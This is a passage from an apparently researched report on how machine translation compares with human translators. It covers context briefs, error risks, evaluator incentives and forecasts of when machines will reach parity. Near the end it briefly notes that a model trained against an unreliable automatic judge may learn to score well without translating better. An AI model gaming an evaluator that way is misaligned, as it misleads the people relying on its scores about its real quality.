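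In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested whether LLMs can use this information when given it. They had models translate English sentences with and without a short brief about the setting, audience and tone. One brief specified a casual, sarcastic message between female friends. Without it, the model translated "I am glad that you agree" into stiff French, with the formal "vous". With it, the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", which is informal and has some of the sarcasm.

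An LLM judge scored how well each translation suited its purpose. In five languages, briefs raised that score by 10.2 points out of 100 on average for models with at least 12 billion parameters, and raised general quality by 2.6 points. In a second test, the gain on social media text was 20 to 26 points in French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, while scores for news hardly changed. With a brief, the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, produced the wrong language or no translation for 45.5% of the Javanese items, up from 7.0% without one.

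Models could also write much of the brief themselves. When Gemma 4 31B inferred the setting, audience and tone from the surrounding paragraph, it achieved 80% of the gain from the prepared briefs. On the Last Translation Benchmark, by contrast, rules that models wrote for themselves hardly helped. The tests and scores differ, but inferring that a chat should sound casual is probably easier than noticing the one word that will be mistranslated.

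The study included no human translations, so it doesn't show that models adapt a text as well as people do. Merx and colleagues also checked the judge against only one native speaker per language, and the correlation between their suitability ratings ranged from 0.54 for Khmer to 0.82 for French. Still, the results undermine the claim that machines can't adapt a translation to a stated purpose. The remaining human advantage is in finding out what the client wants, but a client who already knows can write the brief without a translator.

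### Culture and unclear sources

Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, wrote that the translator of a novel needs, among other things, a native-like command of the target language, knowledge of the author's life and society, imagination, and preferably time spent living among speakers of the source language. LLMs have since acquired much of the factual knowledge from text, but they have no experience of living among speakers of a language.

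Scholars and translators still attribute the difference between human and machine translation to lived experience. In Unibo Magazine's *What does it mean to translate*, an interview published by the University of Bologna, the interviewee says "language machines" cannot grasp meaning, social context or emotion. World Literature Today's *Editor's Note* quotes the translator Ilan Stavans, who calls AI "blunt, insipid, unworldly" but also sees potential in it. These views are consistent with many tests in which readers preferred human translations of fiction. But they don't explain why a lack of lived experience would always affect the translation, and readers in those tests often couldn't tell which version a person had written.

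In the piece quoted by languagehat, Victoria Livingstone cites three researchers who argue that LLMs learn from fixed snapshots of a culture that keeps changing. A model can't have learned an expression that appeared after its training ended. But retraining and web search shorten the delay, and a translator who has lived abroad for twenty years can fall behind too.

Livingstone also cites the writer Ted Chiang, who argues that art depends on thousands of small choices that LLMs don't make as an artist does. Newer models do write out some of their choices. A reader of languagehat had the Chinese model Qwen3 translate "HIP's asthma program", where HIP is a health insurance plan, into Dutch. The model went through several wordings but repeatedly stated, wrongly, that Dutch capitalises all nouns. Older software had made a worse mistake, translating the phrase into Spanish as "asma de la cadera",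 or asthma of the hip. ChatGPT translated the phrase correctly in 2025.

Some source texts are ambiguous on purpose. The *Last Translation Benchmark* includes a famous Latin prophecy to a soldier in which "never" can apply either to returning or to dying in war. Most models translated it into German as saying that he would return and never die in war, which lost the ambiguity. A human translator who notices the ambiguity can try to keep both readings or add a note. If an ambiguity is accidental, the translator can ask the author. An LLM could do any of this too, but it first has to recognise the ambiguity.

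### Rare but serious errors

Current warnings from professionals are mostly about reliability. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article that draws largely on BBC reporting, describes errors found by two translators. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found that AI had translated "le demandeur", the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester". It had also turned a phrase identifying a woman as married into a statement that she was getting married. Carol Bereuter, who translates medical texts, saw AI change μ (micro) to "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high.

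Bereuter says such errors are harder to spot now that AI writes so naturally. Bar-Hillel anticipated this problem in 1960, when he warned that a specialised glossary would be right so often that its rare mistakes would look perfectly sensible, and the post-editor would have no chance to correct them.

François Yvon, a research director at France's national research centre, CNRS, doubts that translation software can become fully reliable while it works with probabilities, because the most likely answer isn't always the right one. He thinks the real breakthrough will come when systems can indicate when their output is uncertain. His argument is a good reason to expect some errors, but it doesn't establish a human lead, since people also make mistakes and neither Yvon nor the two translators give a human error rate for comparison.

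Machine translation is used so widely that even a very low error rate matters. Google Translate translates about a trillion words a month, so one serious error per million words would mean a million serious errors every month.

Colliander also reports a study of 119 Wikipedia articles by the Open Knowledge Association, which translates articles with AI and human editors. The editors changed 27% of the AI's text, and three quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. The work took about nine hours per article, and the association's founder, John Zimmerman, concluded that the texts weren't fit to publish without review. The study has no figure for how many errors a person would have made translating the same articles from scratch.

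A human reviewer doesn't have to translate better than the machine to be useful. If a system makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 medical leaflets and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, one leaflet in 5,000 goes out with such an error. If fluent wording lowers the catch rate to 40%, about one in 1,700 does. The reviewer's value depends on catching errors that the machine misses when it checks its own work. Another model could do the same job if it made different mistakes, but models often fail on the same items.

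### Skill and role

Some work may stay with people even if machines become more accurate. US immigration rules require a translator to certify that a translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to make it. A 2024 US Department of Health and Human Services rule required federally funded health providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. Courts and agencies want someone they can question and, if necessary, penalise. A client with a confidential contract may also prefer a person bound by professional rules.

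These requirements aren't evidence that people translate better. Lawmakers can change them, and a software company could accept liability for its translations or buy insurance against errors. Until then, certified translators may keep their role while doing much less of the translating. Hofstadter feared this in 2018, when he described a future in which translators only correct machine output.

Surveys of translators mostly measure the demand for their work. In a survey by the Swedish union DIK, reported by Colliander, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get assignments, and 46% said it was pushing down pay. A third had changed careers or were considering it. Clients may switch to AI because it is better, or because it is much cheaper and good enough, so these figures don't show whether AI or humans translate better.

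### The interests of the people judging

Many of the people who assess AI translation have something to gain from what they conclude. Farrell is a freelance translator writing for other translators, and he says openly that they must explain the technology's limits to clients if they want to "hold onto" their jobs. Baltié and Bereuter earn their living from the kind of work that AI threatens. They also see an unusual sample of AI output, because clients are more likely to hire a specialist when a text is difficult or a mistake would be expensive.

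The other side has at least as many interests at stake. Microsoft, Google and ByteDance sell or promote the systems whose quality they announce. Microsoft also ranked translators and interpreters among the occupations where generative AI is most applicable, based on 200,000 conversations with its own Copilot. That ranking measures what people use AI for more than how well it translates. Zimmerman's warning against publishing AI translations unreviewed is more persuasive because his association depends on them. His assurance that Wikipedia's editors had flagged far fewer than 1% of the association's articles deserves more caution, because the editors had restricted several of its paid translators over errors such as false citations.

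Bar-Hillel had a practical aim too. He wanted sponsors to pay for translation centres where people and machines worked together, and he thought the hope of full automation was holding these centres back.

Anyone who can read the source can confirm a specific error, such as the change from "micro" to "milli", whatever the motive of the person who reported it. Claims about how often such errors happen are harder to check. That requires a random sample of ordinary work, human translations of the same texts, and judges who don't know which translations are human.

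## Forecasts of when machines will match human translators

Many predictions that machines will match human translators came with dates, which makes them easier to check than arguments that machines never will. The earliest dates passed decades ago with human translators still far ahead. The date of 2024 from a 2016 survey of AI researchers was much more accurate, though whether it was right depends on which human translators the machines are compared with.

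### Georgetown and ALPAC

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program used 250 words and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machine translation in important fields and several languages might well be a reality in five years, perhaps three.

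Five years later, machine output still needed heavy editing. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which US government agencies had set up to review the research, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and the US government cut most of its funding for the field.

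ALPAC described the systems of the 1960s correctly, but its forecast about useful machine translation failed within about a decade. By the late 1970s Canada was using a system called Météo to translate public weather forecasts into French. Météo worked because forecasts use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns. Useful translation turned out to require much less than matching a human translator. If the committee had predicted only that machines would not match professionals for another 30 years, it would have been right.

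### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered questions about when AI would reach various milestones. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, put the median date for translation at 2024, eight years ahead. Forty-two people answered that question, which set these conditions:

- The machine's translation should be "about as good as a human who is fluent in both languages".
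- This human is "unskilled at translation".
- The machine can do it "for most types of text".
- It can do it for "most popular languages", with Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult ones.
- The task counts as "feasible" once a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year if it wanted to.

The forecast sounds much stronger in the paper's abstract, which says AI will "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024. A chart caption describes all the milestones as AI matching or beating human experts or professionals. Anyone who read only the abstract or the chart would judge the forecast by a different standard from the one the researchers had in mind when they answered.

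| Version of the milestone | Verdict for 2024 |
|---|---|
| As good as a fluent but unskilled bilingual | Probably reached for written text in most large languages |
| As good as a professional | Reached in some language pairs, but not in general |
| Better than humans | Depends on which humans |

The first verdict is inferred from WMT's 2024 evaluation, in which at least one machine translation system significantly outscored a professional agency's translation in four of 11 language pairs. Such systems would very probably have matched an untrained bilingual in most of the 11. A direct test would have untrained bilinguals translate the same texts, but WMT hires agencies to produce its human translations.

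Even the full wording is ambiguous. "Most types of text" could mean most categories, so that poetry counts as much as business email, or most of the text that people need translated. "Most popular languages" could mean the majority of popular languages or only the biggest ones. The question also doesn't specify a variety of Arabic, which matters because many systems at WMT25 failed at Egyptian Arabic.

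### Three verdicts on the same forecast

People who checked whether this milestone had been met reached opposite conclusions. Jennifer DeCamp, in *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity*, wrote that Microsoft's 2018 parity announcement came well ahead of the 2024 date. But Läubli and colleagues traced Microsoft's finding to weaknesses in the evaluation. The finding also covered only Chinese-to-English news, far short of most types of text in most popular languages.

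Patrick Levermore (2023) judged that AI had not reached the milestone by February 2023, though he acknowledged that such judgements were somewhat subjective. The writer Scott Alexander came to the same conclusion in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on how well the survey had predicted AI progress. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the verdict might have changed soon afterwards.

The verdict on translation changes the researchers' accuracy score. Levermore graded them with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. The researchers' median forecasts for translation were a 10% chance within three years, 50% within seven and 90% within 15. Levermore allowed a year for the definition of "feasible", which left a deadline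 of 5.5 years, and rounded down to the three-year forecast of 10%.

Levermore marked the translation milestone as missed, so it adds a squared error of 0.01. Marking it as reached would make the error (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and would raise the average over all 32 milestones from 0.21 to about 0.235. For comparison, Levermore calculated that the score would have been 0.24 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.2 times less time.

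A single forecast can't show much about how good the forecasters are. The researchers gave a 10% chance by 2019 and a 90% chance by 2031, so almost any date in between is compatible with their answers. At the usual standards for a statistical test, it takes about 180 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose predicted events happen 70% of the time from one whose predicted events happen 60% of the time.

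### Later surveys

Researchers surveyed later gave later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median answer for a 50% chance of "human-level translation" was ten years, or 2029. Only nine people answered, and their estimates ran from one year to 200. The 200-year answer greatly raised the mean, to 30.6 years.

The 2022 survey used the exact wording of the 2016 survey. By Alexander's count, the median date for translation moved from 2023 to 2027. His date for the 2016 survey is a year earlier than the published one because he used the median answer, while Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They also combined answers to two forms of the question. Respondents usually give later dates when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked for the year in which it becomes likely.

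The forecast date therefore moved four years later in the six years between surveys. Alexander compares this to "Platt's law", an old joke that AI is always about 30 years away. People may choose a number of years that sounds right for a fairly hard problem, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. Across all the milestones, the typical date moved three years later over those six years, about halfway between staying the same and staying equally far in the future.

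The 2022 answers are especially questionable because the respondents gave future dates to things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, but Alexander dates this to 2019. Of the nine milestones that Alexander's judges counted as reached, eight arrived before the date by which the respondents gave them even a 10% chance. The 2027 date for translation may also be too cautious.

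By October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a new group of researchers gave somewhat earlier dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that estimates for translation moved about 2.7 years earlier among people asked to name a year. The change wasn't statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from about two years later to nearly eight years earlier.

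The surveys also included two harder translation milestones. One was to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of human experts, using a single document that exists in both languages. The 2016 median was 16.6 years, or about 2033. The closest experiment, which used the Kalamang grammar book, compared LLMs with a single learner rather than a team. The other milestone, with a median of 2026, was to learn to translate speech in a new language with subtitled films as the only material in that language, although the system could also learn from other languages. The quality of today's products doesn't show whether this milestone has been met, because a system trained on everything available could translate the speech very well without satisfying that condition.

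### Forecasting sites

Metaculus, a site where people compete to make accurate forecasts, has a question from August 2017 titled *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* comparable to that of professional translators. The criterion was 45 BLEU for English to French. The question's background section lists professional translation at 50 BLEU and the best system of the time at 40.56, so a system could meet the criterion by closing only about half the gap with professionals.

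The median forecast on Metaculus, from 160 forecasters, was January 2021, with the middle half of the probability between August 2019 and August 2023. The site settled the question with a date of 2 October 2018, more than two years before the median forecast. This does not show that machines matched professional translators that year, although the question's title implies they did, because no fixed BLEU score corresponds to professional quality. The score depends on the text and on the wording of the reference translation.

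The prediction market Manifold used the survey's wording. In 2025, traders on its *By 2028, can AI perform translation as good as a human* gave a 94% chance that AI would match a fluent but unskilled bilingual by 2028. They gave only 23% for the newly discovered language by the same year. On a separate question, traders gave an 89% chance that AI translators would be "as good as humans" before 2030. If "humans" means skilled professionals, that target is much harder and allows only two more years. The small difference between 94% and 89% then suggests either that traders expected AI to progress quickly from amateur to professional level, or that they paid little attention to the wording.

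Forecasting sites have a reasonable record on AI in general. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts in both groups beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, but by less on the AI questions. This could mean that AI is harder to predict or that people wrote harder questions about it.

### Translated's editing-time curve

The Italian company Translated made the best-known forecast based on a trend. It tracks time to edit, which is the number of seconds per source word that a professional spends checking and correcting a machine translation. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* draws on more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The target is one second per word, about the time a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

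The Next Web (2023) put the time at about 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2023, and predicted that it would reach 1 second in about five years. Translated predicted in a December 2022 press release that machines would reach the target in about six years. Both forecasts assume that the time will keep falling at a constant rate.

The two endpoints are compatible with other curves too. If t is the number of years since 2015, three simple ones that pass through 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022 are:

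- a straight line, 3.5 − 0.214t, which loses the same number of seconds each year
- exponential decline, 3.5 × 0.923ᵗ, which loses 7.7% of the remaining time each year
- a curve that levels off at one second, 1 + 2.5 × 0.877ᵗ, which loses 12.3% of the remaining distance to the target each year

| Seconds per word | 2017 | 2019 | 2026 | 2031 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.07 | 2.64 | 1.14 | 0.07 | About 2027 |
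| Exponential decline | 2.98 | 2.54 | 1.45 | 0.97 | About 2031 |
| Levelling off at 1 second | 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.59 | 1.31 | Never |

The curves differ by at most about 0.17 seconds between 2015 and 2022, so telling them apart would require very precise data. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives around three seconds for 2017, which fits all three curves. Translated describes its trend as surprisingly linear, and it has far more data than these endpoints. But the trend can't stay linear for long, since a straight line would reach zero in 2031 and then go negative.

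"Never" is also a bit misleading for the third curve, which comes within a tenth of a second of the target by about 2040, a difference few customers would notice. The 2026 column is more useful as a test, because an average for this year, calculated in the same way as the older ones, would show fairly clearly whether the straight line had held.

Small differences in the inputs also change the projected date. MultiLingual gives the 2022 figure as "just over" two seconds. If it was 2.2 seconds, the straight line reaches the target in mid-2028 instead of late 2026. The same article puts the decline at little more than a tenth of a second per year, which would delay the target until the early 2030s. However, its own figures for 2017 and 2022 imply nearly twice that rate.

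Even a perfect extrapolation would not show that machines match humans at translation in general. Translated's data covered only jobs into six languages with plenty of data (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). The company also removed sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, attributing the delay to interruptions or unusual complexity. The removed sentences probably included some of the machine's worst translations.

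Translated also removed sentences that needed no edits, which makes the target harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of sentences need no changes and take one second per word to check, while the other 40% take three seconds per word. The average for all sentences is 1.8 seconds, but the published average, which covers only edited sentences, is 3. If the share needing no changes rises to 80%, the average for all sentences falls to 1.4, but the published average stays at 3. The measure can therefore miss real progress, and it may never reach one second because it includes only sentences that an editor had to change.

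Editing time can also fall because editors miss more errors, which is a risk as machine output becomes more fluent. Translated reports that the quality of its finished translations did not change significantly over the period. By the company's count, raw machine output in 2022 still had about 50 errors per 1,000 words, compared with 10 after one professional had reviewed it and 5 after a second review.

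Translated suggests that the trend was linear because each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources and the industry kept supplying them. If so, the forecast depends on computing power and data continuing to grow at that pace. The company sells machine translation, so it benefits if people believe the technology will soon match its best translators.

### The human share of winning clusters

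A similar calculation with WMT's results gives an even less reliable date. The human translation was in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 (64%) and 6 of 15 in 2025 (40%). A straight line through those two points falls 24 percentage points a year, to 16% in 2026 (about one of the six pairs with a human entry) and to zero before the 2027 evaluation. In 2026, however, a human translation had the highest average score of any entry.

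That result doesn't strictly refute the line, because an average score and a share of winning clusters are different measures. But the line had little support to begin with. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the line describes the trend well. With so few language pairs, the true change between 2024 and 2025 could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 61 points to a rise of 14, even if the tests had been identical. A fall of 61 points would put the zero date in 2026, while a rise of 14 would mean that people were gaining ground.

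If people and the best machine were equally good in every language pair, the human translation would still be in the winning cluster in nearly all of them. A share of zero would mean that a machine was significantly better in every pair, so zero is also the wrong target for a forecast of parity. The editing-time curve and the winning-cluster line therefore give similar dates for quite different events.

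### Why the dates are unreliable

The human standard differs from one forecast to the next. The 2016 survey used an untrained bilingual, Translated's data used highly ranked freelancers, and WMT used an agency's translator. The standard can also rise as machines improve. If translators start from machine output and improve it, their translations may stay slightly ahead for as long as they can find something to fix. Machines could match translators working without them years earlier.

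Some future tests may have no human translation for comparison, as with ten of the WMT26 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied. Results on those tests can't show whether machines match human translators.

Scores also stop rising near the top of a scale. In the larger WMT25 languages, the best-rated translations averaged almost 99 out of 100, which leaves about one point for further improvement. A forecaster could mistake this limit for stalled progress. Harder texts leave more room for improvement but lower the scores, so a chart that joins the two tests shows a decline in quality that never happened. Automatic scores have the further problem that developers train systems on them.

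Changes of method are the hardest thing to anticipate. ALPAC was assessing rule-based programs. The researchers in the 2016 survey answered just before Google replaced its statistical system with a neural one, and those in the 2022 survey answered a few months before ChatGPT. Forecasters who extrapolate before such a change have no information about what follows it. Translated, however, found that editing times fell smoothly as its translators moved from statistical to neural systems, perhaps because they switched at different times, so a smooth trend in editing times can hide a sudden improvement in the software.

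Machine translation also improves at different times in different languages, so there isn't one date for "translation". Suppose machines match professionals in one of ten languages in 2020 and in one more every two years. They would match them in most of the languages (six) by 2030 and in all ten by 2038, so forecasts for "most" and "all" would differ by eight years. Real progress is less regular. In 2025, Gemini outscored the human translation into Bhojpuri but was still ten points behind in Icelandic, and the smallest languages may have no usable test.

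Machines can appear to match human translators too early because small tests can miss rare errors. If no dangerous errors turn up in a test of 200 documents, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of documents. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 documents without a dangerous error, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Machines could match people's average score well before anyone could show that they were equally safe for translating medical leaflets.

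### The case for rapid closure

A better argument than any of these trend lines for expecting the remaining gap to close within a few years is that the leading translators are now general-purpose models. Progress in reasoning, vision or the use of long documents can therefore improve translation even if nobody is working on translation. Several of the human leads found in 2026 depend on those abilities. The systems behind the Last Translation Benchmark often missed a clue that they could use once a rule pointed it out, and at WMT26 much of the human lead over PseudoRef came from spoken clips for which its models had no video or audio.

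Those abilities have been improving quickly, including on visual questions, which had been a particular weakness. Translation tests also lag behind the models, so part of the human lead measured this year may already be gone. The strongest systems in the WMT26 comparisons included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

Researchers have also brought forward their forecasts for some intellectual tasks that seemed much harder than translation. By Alexander's count, the median date for AI that could prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 one. The median date for AI that could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027.

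By late 2025, AI's benchmark results had exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the nine months to spring 2026, the institute's panel of experts and highly accurate forecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact.

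Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress, though. In a separate survey about 2025, their combined predictions were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. An analyst who had raised the benchmark predictions to correct for earlier underestimates would have been less accurate.

It is also hard to predict which abilities will improve first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. They expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds first, but it still couldn't do so when Alexander wrote, even though it had already learned to write good school essays.

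A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model working on mathematics can try thousands of approaches and keep only the correct ones. No program can check a translation as reliably, and a model trained with an unreliable judge may learn to score well without translating better. The automatic judge used for HardMTBench, for example, may already be unable to distinguish the newest models from slightly older ones.

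General progress is therefore a good reason to expect further gains in translation and to distrust forecasts of a long plateau, but it doesn't show when machines will match human translators. The argument is strongest for errors that come from missing context or failing to notice a problem, since newer models are getting better at avoiding both. It is weaker for literary style, where developers lack a good measure to train on, and for undocumented facts about small languages.

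### A forecast that could be settled

Many of these disputes would disappear if forecasters agreed in advance on what would count. A usable question might be whether, by the end of 2028, the best publicly available system will match experienced professionals on ordinary paid work in 20 named languages. The question would also have to specify:

- a random sample of real jobs, including speech and fiction in stated proportions
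- two independent professional translations of each text, made from scratch with a realistic amount of time
- professional judges who see the whole document and don't know which translations are human
- a margin that counts as equal, such as two points out of 100
- a separate limit on serious errors
- what happens if no one pays for the test

A smaller margin requires a larger test. If the difference between human and machine scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across documents, a test of 200 documents has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is too wide to show that two translators are within two points of each other. With 2,400 documents, the margin of error falls to one point. Testing 20 languages this way would take 48,000 documents, each with two human translations, and judges would still have to score the translations.

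That would be expensive, so forecasters will probably keep using cheaper substitutes such as WMT rankings or editing times. These can still settle useful questions if the wording matches the measurement. For example, "Will a machine significantly outscore the agency's translation in at least ten of WMT's language pairs?" has a clear answer if WMT commissions enough human translations, but that answer would not establish whether machines translate as well as people.
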